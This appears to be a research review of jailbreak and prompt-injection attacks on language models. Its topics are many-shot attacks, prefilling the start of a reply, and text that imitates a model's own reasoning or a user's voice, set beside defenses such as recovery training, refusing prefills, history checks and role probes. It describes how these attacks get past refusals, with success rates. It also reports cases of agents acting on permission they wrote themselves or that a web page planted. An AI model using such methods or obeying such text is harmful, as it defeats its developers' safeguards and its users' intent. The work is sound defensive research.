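Tasks that give the model no character to imitate provide clearer evidence that a pattern is enough to change its next answer. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama example sentences about finance with scrambled labels, so that a positive sentence might be marked "neutral". The model learned the new labels along a similar curve, even though the examples implied nothing about its personality or past conduct.

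Some of the effect may come from the length of the context rather than from imitation. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that long stretches of harmless or even meaningless text also weakened refusals in open models, and that the length of the context mattered more than its content. But most of their prompts also contained an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, and when the instruction was benign, the models still largely refused harmful requests. The added text may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to that instruction without being an attack on its own.

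These results suggest that examples can work without appearing to be the model's own, but examples that do appear to be its own might still work better. None of these experiments presented the same dialogues once as the model's own replies and once as those of a different, named assistant.

### Training a model to break the pattern

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) combined two remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. The first was input cleaning, which removes real role tags from the user's text so that an attacker has to invent substitutes. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 conversations, some of them ordinary chats and others attacks that ended with the assistant refusing or answering politely. Half of the attacks used real tags and half used invented ones.

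They then tested attacks with up to 48 examples and had two other models judge the replies. On one set of harmful questions, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate replies from about 55% to 98%. On the insults, the share rose from about 4% to between 97% and 100%, depending on the judge. Input cleaning alone was enough for the harmful questions, but in the insult test more than half of the replies were still inappropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that input cleaning worked as well as it did partly because such a small model has trouble interpreting unfamiliar tags.

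Unlike Anil and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning flattened the slope, and on the insults it became essentially flat. They attribute this to the training examples that contained invented tags. The length of the training attacks may also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so some test attacks were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as the ones they tested. Their result shows that a model can learn to resist attacks of a familiar length, but longer ones might still work. For one set of harmful questions, they projected that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, which would need a context window four times as long as the one they used.

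The training had few side effects. The model learned a harmless task from examples just as well as before, and it refused fewer innocent requests. But in long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies.

Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies, hoping it would learn to tell that assistant from itself. This flattened the slope very effectively, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behavior.

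### One safe example at the end

Chen and colleagues' remedy, SafeEnd, needs no training. Whoever runs the model adds one invented exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's message. This relies on the same imitation as the attack, but gives the model a refusal to imitate.

The added exchange reduced the attack success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o, and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's refusal rate barely changed on two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, rising from 9.0% to 9.2% on one and from 8.0% to 8.4% on the other.

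The size of the improvement is less certain for Qwen2.5-7B, because Chen and colleagues report two different undefended rates with 32 examples: 39.5% in one experiment and about 22% in another. Both are far above the 3.5% they report with SafeEnd.

The position of the safe exchange matters a great deal. Against Llama, the attack still succeeded 58.0% of the time with the exchange at the start of the context and 42.5% with it in the middle. Similarly, when Anil and colleagues put several refusals before an attack with 205 examples, its success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning both before and after the attack reduced the rate to 2%.

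Neither explanation of the attack accounts for this difference, at least in its simple form. Bigelow and colleagues' formula counts examples and Chen and colleagues' averages them, so the order makes no difference in either. Chen and colleagues say that the safe exchange pulls the activations for the harmful request back toward refusal. But these models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so an exchange that comes after the request can't change the request's activations. It must instead affect the activations that follow the exchange, where the model begins its reply.

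## What happens when someone else writes the start of the reply?

SafeEnd puts an invented refusal just before the model's answer. A prefill supplies the first words of the answer itself. A few words are often enough to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, so an attacker who can prefill the answer doesn't need hundreds of invented dialogues.

### What prefills are for

Developers adopted prefilling for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response* recommended it for steering Claude, controlling the format of its output and keeping it in character during role-play. For example, a developer who needs a reply in a strict data format can write the opening bracket, and the model will normally continue with data instead of a greeting.

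Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists other uses for prefills, such as skipping introductions, resuming an interrupted reply and refreshing the model's context in a long conversation. Researchers also use prefills to put a model in a situation they choose, as Tsui did with arithmetic errors.

Writing the start of a model's reply can also get around unnecessary refusals. Suppose a model declines to tell a nurse which common medicines are dangerous to take together. If the nurse's software begins the answer, the model will probably finish it. But the method works the same way whether or not the refusal was justified.

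### Why the first few words matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the standard explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. If those tokens don't begin a refusal, the model continues much as it would have without the training.

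Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and a similar Gemma model from Google. Each model began about 96% of its replies with the same one or two stock refusal phrases. The researchers then took the base versions of similar models, which have had no safety training, and prefilled their replies with the opening of a refusal. Without the prefill, 68.6% of the Llama base model's replies and 85.4% of the Gemma base model's were harmful. With the prefill, the rates fell to 2.1% to 16.4% for Llama and 1.0% to 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the prefill's wording.

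A base model's training text contains many refusals, and people who begin by declining a request seldom go on to grant it. Safety training could therefore succeed in ordinary tests just by making the first words of a refusal more likely. The experiment shows that this shortcut works, but not that developers' training methods rely on it.

To find out, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version, one token at a time. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each request. Both versions then read the same answer, and at each position the researchers compared the probabilities that the two gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

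D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the base model's. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that doesn't. At the start of the reply, the probability of the refusal token is 99% in the safety-trained model and 10% in the base model, so D is about 2.2. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the probability of returning to a refusal is 15% in the safety-trained model and still 10% in the base model. D is now about 0.01, so the two models behave almost alike.

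For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Safety training might not be the only reason. Later words in any text are often easier to predict from what precedes them, which would make two models agree more even if one was better at refusing. However, the divergence at later tokens rose considerably when the researchers trained Llama differently, so the low values weren't inevitable.

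Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this effect of training. First, people who write sample replies rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses, so the model sees few, if any, examples of recovery. Second, reinforcement learning scores replies the model writes itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize. Tsui explains uncorrected errors similarly.

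### What a prefill does to the odds

The probability of a harmful reply is the product of two others:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer 1% of the time and, once it has begun, continues 57% of the time. It then gives a harmful reply to 0.57% of requests, which looks safe. With a prefill, someone else writes the start of the reply, so the harmful answer has always begun and the rate rises to 57%, even though the model hasn't changed.

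The 57% comes from Qi and colleagues, who prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the start of a harmful answer. The attack success rate was close to zero with no prefill, 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first few words. The base model's rate without a prefill was 68.6%, which is a rough ceiling, and the prefilled model came fairly close to it.

The same arithmetic can explain attacks that don't involve a prefill. If the model in the example answers the same request 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 44%, because any reply may miss the usual opening by luck. Some attackers also use software to search for odd strings of text that, when added to a request, make the model more likely to write the compliant opening that a prefill would have supplied.

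Fine-tuning provides the best evidence that the first tokens are a cause of the problem. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. They then ran similar training with a penalty for changing the model's original token probabilities, and made the penalty much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. The rate of harmful replies reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

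### Training a model to recover

If models can't recover from a bad start because their training had no examples of recovery, adding some should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256. Each consists of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal, which often cuts the answer off mid-sentence. They chose the length of the harmful part at random. Half the time it was zero, so that the model was also trained to refuse from the start, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100 tokens.

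The researchers mixed harmless requests, paired with the model's original answers, into the training data to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows how often each attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
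| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request by a search program | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated attempts with varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training made Llama only slightly worse in ordinary use. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time after the training, down from 51.8% before. The examples also helped against attacks outside the training data, as the last two rows show, although the search program still succeeded about half as often as before. Someone with access to the weights could still undo much of the protection by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.

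All the prefills in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training. Ackerman and Panickssery's test of their defense had a similar limitation. A prefill of several hundred tokens, or one in an unusual style, might succeed against the retrained model more often than the 4.5% measured.

Researchers call this kind of recovery backtracking, and have since applied it to prefilled reasoning as well as prefilled replies. Others have tried to make refusals deeper without writing recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and compares the result with standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Across three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies about three times as much in total as DPO did. Between the 20th and 100th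 tokens, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with DPO. The models trained in stages also resisted prefills better.

Judging by the 3.3 figure, standard training seems to have some effect deep into a reply, so "shallow" is a matter of degree. The unsafe replies came from the same collection as the training data, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

A model may also have the information it needs to stop, even while it continues a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) paused models partway through their replies, inserted the role tag that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the activations there. A simple classifier could use these activations to detect whether the reply was harmful, and the signal grew clearer as the harmful text got longer. The signal was much weaker at the last token of the reply itself, and inserting an ordinary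 line break instead of the tag didn't work nearly as well.

This resembles Tsui's steering experiment, in which Llama sometimes wrote a new assistant tag before correcting an error. In both cases, a new turn seems to prompt the model to assess the text instead of just continuing it. Whoever runs the model could insert such a tag during a reply as a safety check, but someone running it on their own computer could leave the check out.

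Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, remain highly exposed to prefill attacks. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the safety research organization FAR.AI, tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 such models and found all of them vulnerable, often with success rates above 95%.

### Closing the interface

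A company that runs its own models can refuse prefills. Anthropic began doing so with Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). All the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if the last message in a request is a partial reply for Claude to continue. Earlier models still accept prefills.

Anthropic says it made the change because its models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so most tasks that once needed prefilling no longer do. It does not present the change as a security measure. Developers who need a strict format can now use a feature that forces the output to fit a given structure. Anthropic also says that newer models refuse more appropriately and that a clear request should be enough to avoid unnecessary refusals.

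Rejecting prefills protects the model from them but doesn't make it better at resisting them. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most other measures of alignment, so general progress in alignment doesn't automatically fix this weakness. Customers can't prefill either model, so the result doesn't directly affect them.

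*Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) reported that several commercial providers supported prefilling, as did much of the open-source software for running models. OpenAI lets developers supply complete earlier replies that no model wrote.

Claude's newer models also accept earlier assistant turns that someone else wrote, because the restriction on prefills covers only the end of the conversation. Anil and colleagues' invented dialogues and the scripted answer in Meincke and colleagues' commitment test don't need a prefill, since both are complete turns followed by a new user message.

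### Checking the history

Later in 2026, Anthropic began checking for some changes to earlier messages. Its interface returns Claude's reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the software sends back with the next message. Amazon Web Services' *Thinking encryption* explains that the encrypted text is also used to verify that Claude generated the block. A customer therefore can't write their own reasoning in a thinking block and pass it off as Claude's.

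According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to the feature, each reasoning block is tied under the new check to the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed when the block is sent back, the request either fails or goes ahead without the affected blocks, depending on the settings.

The check started on September 1 with Claude Fable 5.1 and applied only to accounts created on or after August 31. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 followed within six weeks under the same rule. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that for older accounts using that model, an edited history causes an error only if the developer asks for one. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which were released on November 9.

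Anthropic's help-center article *Preserved thinking* says the aim is to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. By editing the conversation before a thinking block, a user could get Claude to decrypt its hidden reasoning and print it, and a rival could collect such reasoning on a large scale. This concern is unrelated to manipulating the model's answers.

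The check still makes some manipulation harder. For example, a user can't keep Claude's genuine reasoning while replacing the question that led to it. But the check protects only the link between the reasoning and its context, not the whole history. A developer can drop the reasoning blocks, and the edited conversation will then go through. Developers can also add a turn written by another company's model at the end of the history without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning. There are good reasons to allow this, such as switching between models during a task, but it means Claude still receives replies it never wrote.

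The check also complicates some remedies for bad text in a conversation, such as the deletions that Li and colleagues and Shnaidman tested. On the newer Claude models, deleting a reply invalidates all the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a history to also remove every later thinking block. That is probably wise even without the check, since the model may have repeated or relied on the injected text in its reasoning. But the model then has to work without that reasoning, and Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase how much text the model generates.

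Another approach is to stop relying on the client to supply the conversation history. Since November 2, Anthropic has been testing message threads, which keep the conversation on its servers so that the client sends only new messages. The feature is optional, and Anthropic presents it as a way to make requests smaller and replies faster. A service could use something similar to guarantee that every earlier reply is genuine, but developers would lose the sample answers and model switching they now rely on.

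### What these measures can't reach

None of this applies to open-weight models. Whoever runs one controls the entire sequence of tokens, including the role tags and the model's reasoning, and can remove any check in the surrounding software. The only protection that stays with the model is what training put into its weights, and an attacker can fine-tune those too. Recovery training therefore matters more for open-weight models than for models behind a company's interface, although nobody has shown that it would withstand all the prefills in the FAR.AI study.

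Summaries are a problem for both kinds of model. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task with tools, can fill its context window and then continue from a summary of its earlier work. Since September 14, Anthropic's interface has been able to write and sign such a summary. The signature can show where the summary came from, but not whether it is true. If a web page has convinced the agent that its user approved a payment, the agent may record the approval as a fact, and its genuine summary then contains someone else's claim. Memory software's notes can similarly carry over an earlier assistant's sycophancy.

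Handovers between agents also lose information about where a claim came from. One agent may pass its findings to another as an ordinary message, or a service may switch models mid-task. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to an older model, Anthropic drops Fable's reasoning blocks. The older model sees the earlier replies without the reasoning behind them, so it can't check whether a conclusion came from careful work or a planted sentence.

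Developers can limit the damage by restricting what a model's own words can authorize. In October, Anthropic changed the web-fetching tool in its hosted agent service so that it opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. If a document tricks the agent into writing an address that contains private data, the tool won't open it, because the address appears only in Claude's own output. The rule works even if the model has been completely fooled, but it covers only one kind of action.

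An interface has the least control over text in ordinary messages that imitates the model's replies, because user messages and documents can contain anything. Anthropic even relies on this in its advice for resuming an interrupted reply. Now that developers can't prefill the unfinished text, Anthropic suggests quoting the end of it in a user message, describing the quote as Claude's previous response and asking Claude to continue. The model can't confirm that description, which takes the same form as Wang and Koch's false notes about earlier answers.

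## How does a model recognise its own reasoning?

A provider's checks on reasoning blocks don't cover imitated reasoning in a user's message or on a web page. The style of such text suggests that the model wrote it, but its tag marks it as coming from elsewhere. Ye and colleagues argue that models then rely more on how the text sounds than on its tag. They call this role confusion, because text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority. In their view, it explains prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from a source that has no right to instruct it.

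### How a role probe works

Testing this idea requires measuring which role a model has internally assigned to a piece of text. Ye and colleagues built role probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate which role tag surrounds each token.

In real conversations, text tagged as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on them could learn either cue. To separate the two, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, one tagged as system text and the others as user text, reasoning, an assistant's reply and tool output. Only the tags differ between copies, so the probe has to learn how the tags affect the model's activations.

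Position could still reveal whether text was reasoning or a reply, since many models put their reasoning at the start of the assistant's turn and the reply after it. The researchers therefore added random filler of varying length, so that a late position didn't always mean a reply.

They ran every copy through the model and recorded the activations at each token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves. They then fitted a linear classifier, which gives each role a score by taking a weighted sum of the activations, and turns the five scores into probabilities:

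P(role r) = e^(score of r) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all five roles

If a token scores 3 for reasoning, 1 for user text and 0 for each of the other three roles, its probability of being reasoning is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 2.7 + 3), or about 78%. The researchers call this probability the token's CoTness, and define Userness, Assistantness and the rest in the same way.

CoTness measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that a reasoning tag produces. It doesn't measure whether the model wrote the text, because web passages in the training set count as reasoning when they are copied inside reasoning tags, even though they weren't the model's reasoning.

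### One conversation, three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues' probe had not been trained on conversations, so they checked that it worked on a short one about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies.

They then deleted every tag. The reasoning still had a CoTness of 83%, which suggests that the probe had learned more than the effect of tags. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, and the reasoning had 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. In this model, a reasoning style seems to produce much the same internal state as a reasoning tag, and to outweigh a tag that contradicts it.

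The researchers repeated the comparison on four models with 200 real conversations. They kept the users' messages, had each model write its own replies, and put everything in tool tags. The table shows the average probability the probe assigned to each text's original role.

| Model | User's text, user tags | User's text, tool tags | Model's replies, assistant tags | Model's replies, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
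| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

If tags determined the role, the figures under tool tags would be close to zero. Instead they fell by at most 12 points.

This replication didn't include reasoning. In a later account of the work, Ye and colleagues write that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer had as clear an internal boundary around reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's was especially good. The 85%, 83% and 85% therefore come from one conversation with a model that is especially good at distinguishing reasoning. There is broader evidence that a model's ordinary replies keep their role under the wrong tag.

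### The style and the argument

The probes measure internal states, but role confusion is also a claim about how models behave. In tests by Ye and colleagues, models often obeyed text that imitated their own reasoning, even though it came through a less trusted channel.

The quality of the argument in such text can't explain much of why it works. When the researchers compared plausible justifications for compliance with absurd ones that had no bearing on the request, the plausible ones succeeded 63% of the time and the absurd ones 60%.

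Next they had another model reword each passage in ordinary language, which kept the argument but removed the style. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a large drop on every model they tested. On gpt-oss-20b they also removed only some features of the style. Success rates were then between those for the original and fully reworded passages, and versions with lower CoTness never succeeded more often than versions with higher CoTness.

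The same pattern appeared across 626 attempts on that model, half with the original style and half reworded. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. The researchers measured CoTness from the input, before the model had written anything.

### Does the model take the text for its own?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model mistakes the text for its own reasoning and so acts on the text's conclusion without checking it. The two ablations fit this explanation, but also a simpler one. In training, text in this style nearly always precedes a reply that carries out its conclusion. A model could learn to continue that pattern directly, without first representing the text as its own. This would also explain why absurd reasons still work and why rewording the text breaks the pattern.

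Rewording also changes several things at once, and can make a passage less forceful or less predictable to the model. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) found with newer open models that text in the target's own reasoning voice generally worked better than text in another model's, and that tags mattered too. This makes it less likely that just any reasoning style will work. But a model can also predict its own style best, so the comparison doesn't show whether the text worked better because it was familiar or because the model treated it as its own.

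The link between CoTness and success has a similar weakness, because the 626 attempts mix two styles. If style affects both CoTness and the model's compliance, they will rise together even if neither causes the other. Mogford, a professional AI security tester, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and found effects in the same direction. But among passages of the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which ones would succeed.

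Mogford then tried to change the internal reading without changing the text. Steering the activations along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness but hardly affected compliance. This doesn't establish that the reading is only a by-product, because steering along a direction taken from the difference between successful and failed attacks hardly affected compliance either. The method may have been too weak to detect any cause.

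A stronger intervention, replacing the activations of a styled passage with those of its reworded version, cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it as much. With only 16 harmful questions, the experiment can't rule out modest differences. About 95% of the difference between the styled and reworded activations lay outside the directions that the probe uses. Mogford takes this as a hint that the probe misses what matters, but leaves the causal question open.

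Ye, replying online as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions measure the model's role representation but don't control it. Ye also conceded that the experiment with reasoning styles is harder to interpret, because rewording changes so much, and based the causal claim mainly on another experiment.

In that experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page that an agent had to summarize. They framed the same command in 212 ways and measured its Userness over the command's tokens alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Among framings that claimed the same role, a rise of 10 points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

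Economists use a similar method called instrumental variables when they can't manipulate a cause directly. They find something that changes the suspected cause and check whether the outcome changes too. Here the framing changes the role the model represents, and compliance changes with it. Compliance can't have caused the reading, because the reading came first. Ye argues that anything else that caused both the reading and compliance would have to be the perceived role itself or a part of it.

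The argument works only if the framing affects compliance through the perceived role alone. A framing that sets a command apart from the rest of a web page might also make the command more noticeable, which could make it succeed more often regardless of who appears to have sent it. This experiment is still better evidence than the rewording, because the command stays the same. But it concerns text that the model mistakes for a user's, so it supports the general theory of role confusion more than the specific claim about a model's own reasoning.

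In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarize, and trained a probe to tell the two apart from the models' activations. The probe still worked when they reversed the link between role and formatting. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, they then took the average difference between the two kinds of activation as a role direction and edited it directly to test whether it had a causal effect.

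To test whether this direction affected behavior, the researchers took pairs of requests that called for different tools and copied one request's position along the direction into the other. In layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool 82% to 98% of the time. In layers 8 to 16 it never did, although a probe could already read the role before layer 18. Being able to read a role from a layer's activations therefore doesn't show that the model's next action depends on that signal at that layer.

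The switching result is also odd because both requests in each pair came from the user and were meant to be carried out, so they had the same role. If copying a "role" coordinate from one to the other changes which tool the model uses, the direction must contain information about something besides role. In another test, editing along this direction reduced attack success from 46% to 26% without harming ordinary tasks, but that reduction may not come entirely from a change in perceived role either.

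Researchers could test ownership more directly by keeping a passage in the model's reasoning style and adding a credible note that another model wrote it. If the model obeys because it mistakes the text for its own, the note should lower both CoTness and compliance, but if the style triggers compliance directly, compliance should stay high. Kumaran and colleagues found that such a note stopped Gemma from sticking to an earlier answer, but nobody in these studies has tried it with imitated reasoning.

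### When a tag matters

Role confusion seems to contradict the self-correction blind spot. Moving an error into a model's own turn made the model less likely to correct it, and steering along Tsui's conversational-role direction changed the correction rate. Neither should have happened if models largely ignored tags.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found another large effect of tags. They placed a wrong claim, such as an incorrect product in a math problem, inside a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory, with the same request to check. They counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it.

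The best of these labels raised the correction rate by between 23 and 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The other two showed no significant gain. In math problems, Llama-3.3-70B never corrected the claim when it appeared only in the reasoning, but corrected it 60.0% of the time when a copy also appeared in a user message and 86.7% when the copy was in a memory note. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

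The extra copy complicates the comparison because the model saw the claim once when it appeared only in the reasoning, but twice in the other conditions, the second time just before the request to check. To separate the effect of the role tag from the effect of setting the claim apart, Chen and colleagues also presented the copy in brackets and other wrappers that named no role. They attribute part of the gain to each. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the tags affected what they said about the mistake more than whether they could solve the problem.

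These findings are compatible with role confusion if tags and style both contribute to the role that a model represents, with style contributing more. Some invented numbers show how. Let a strong user style add 4 to the log-odds that a text is the user's, a user tag add 2, and a tool tag subtract 2:

| Text | With a user tag | With a tool tag |
|---|---|---|
| Strong user style | 99.8% | 88% |
| Neutral style | 88% | 12% |

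Changing the tag shifts the log-odds by 4 in both cases, but this has a large effect on the probability for neutral text and a small one for text with a strong style. The top row closely matches the figures for gpt-oss-20b. A short arithmetic claim belongs in the bottom row because it sounds much the same whoever makes it. The tag's effect is therefore visible in Tsui's and Chen's experiments, while Ye and colleagues test the tag against a style that usually outweighs it.

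This explains how both results can hold, but no experiment has tested it directly. Researchers could write the same error in a neutral style and in the model's own reasoning style, then place each version in the user's turn and in the model's turn. If the explanation is right, moving the error between turns should change how often the model corrects it much more for the neutral version.

Models also differ in which cues mislead them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a snippet of a conversation came from a tool. In one test, the snippet sounded like a different role from its true one. In the other, the snippet was random web text that gave no clue to its role, but fake formatting suggested that a new message had begun. The misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the fake formatting did.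 GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with the misleading content. So style isn't the main cue for every model, and a model that resists a misleading style may still not be relying on the real tags.

### Ranking text by its source

Ranking instructions by source, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* does, can work only if the model correctly identifies the source of each passage. If the model internally represents a tool's output as a user's message, it may follow the ranking perfectly and still obey the wrong text.

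In principle, identifying the source of a piece of text is easy. Developers mark the start of each message with special tokens that software never produces from ordinary text, so no user or web page can insert one. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model only has to find the most recent special token and read the role that follows it, which a two-layer transformer could do. But in ordinary training data, style and formatting also identify the role almost perfectly. A model that relies on them makes few mistakes, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the more secure method of relying on the special tokens.

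In one test, a tool's output contained a malicious request that imitated the style and formatting of a user's message. The test compared how often each model carried out this request with how often it did the same task when the user really asked for it. Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% of the time for the user and 29.7% for the imitation, so the true source made practically no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two better, complying 34.8% of the time for the user and 22.0% for the imitation. Attackers in the test could put any characters into the tool's output, but some real tools would filter them.

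The system role, which ranks highest, has a similar weakness. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b represented the first tokens in its context as system text even without tags. A correctly tagged system prompt that began at the 100th token had a Systemness of only about 5%. If this holds for other models, developers can't rely on a system tag to give instructions that come later in the context their intended priority.

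Mistakes can also occur without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude sometimes writes text in its own turn that sounds like a user's command, and later treats it as a real instruction. An agent that needs a user's permission could then act on permission it had written itself.

Developers can train models to resist known imitations, but this doesn't necessarily teach them to read the tags. Ye and colleagues write that leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning. Writing as charlescye, Ye suspects from informal observation that such training may make models rely less on their real chain of thought, which would also make that text a poorer guide to what they will do. Relying less on it would be a serious drawback, since models do much of their sequential work in that text.

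Edelman and colleagues show more directly how training can replace one insecure cue with another. They trained a very small transformer on artificial conversations, and it learned to identify roles mainly by content. When they trained it to resist misleading content, it switched to formatting and became vulnerable to fake formatting. Defenses also transferred poorly in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. Training it on fake formatting gave no protection against misleading content. Training it on misleading content helped slightly against some kinds of fake formatting, but not against imitations of Qwen's own formatting.

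Another approach leaves the model unchanged and looks for the confusion from outside. The software that runs a model has a record of every message's true role, so it can compare that role with a probe's reading and flag any mismatch. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens, which contain no style to learn from. These probes separated clean conversations from successful imitations almost perfectly and did better than probes trained on examples of attacks, but they can't detect an injection that works without imitating another role.

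Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adaptation of the earlier probes and got weaker results. They measured how much injected text resembled a system message, whereas most of Ye and colleagues' attacks imitated a different role. Their score is the chance that a random attack gets a higher reading than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a Qwen model, the probe scored 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On a Gemma model, it scored 0.80 and 0.76. Role readings therefore seem to be related to whether the model obeys an injection, not just to whether one is present. A method that tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

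Some defenses don't rely on style. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) protects agents by checking forged reasoning against what actually happened. An earlier defense stopped simple forgeries but failed when attackers reworded them, whereas this check reduced the success rate of both kinds to zero on three older models. Without the check, reworded forgeries succeeded on 98% to 100% of attempts against the stronger GPT models and 44% against the small Llama-3.1-8B. The paper takes this as a sign that the threat grows with capability, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the newer closed models' resistance to imitated reasoning suggests the opposite. The check can expose a false claim that the agent has already completed a step, but a forged argument about what to do next may make no claim about past events for it to verify.

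## Can a model tell that text in its turn was written by someone else?

Asking a model whether it wrote the text in its turn is simpler than using a probe, which needs access to the model's activations, or a log of past events, which needs software to keep it. Wang and colleagues use "prefill awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell whether it wrote the text, and they measured this separately from whether the model goes along with the text.

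### Why the questions are harmless

Wang and colleagues used questions about everyday choices, such as cotton or satin sheets, because a model's reaction to harmful or political text is hard to interpret. If a model rejects an inserted plan to seize power, it may have detected that it didn't write the plan, or it may be rejecting the plan's content, as it would if a user proposed it. If the inserted text is a political opinion, the model may reason that an assistant like itself would never say such a thing. The researchers had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions and removed near-duplicates, which left 1,527.

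Eight models allowed prefills and had enough stable preferences to test, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had 652. In the main experiment, the researchers inserted text that the tested model had written itself. They asked it to argue for its preferred option in about half of cases and for the other option in the rest. They then placed this text in a new conversation as unfinished reasoning, the opening of a reply or a complete earlier reply. Some companies don't let customers prefill a model's hidden reasoning, so for those models the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, between tags that marked it as thinking.

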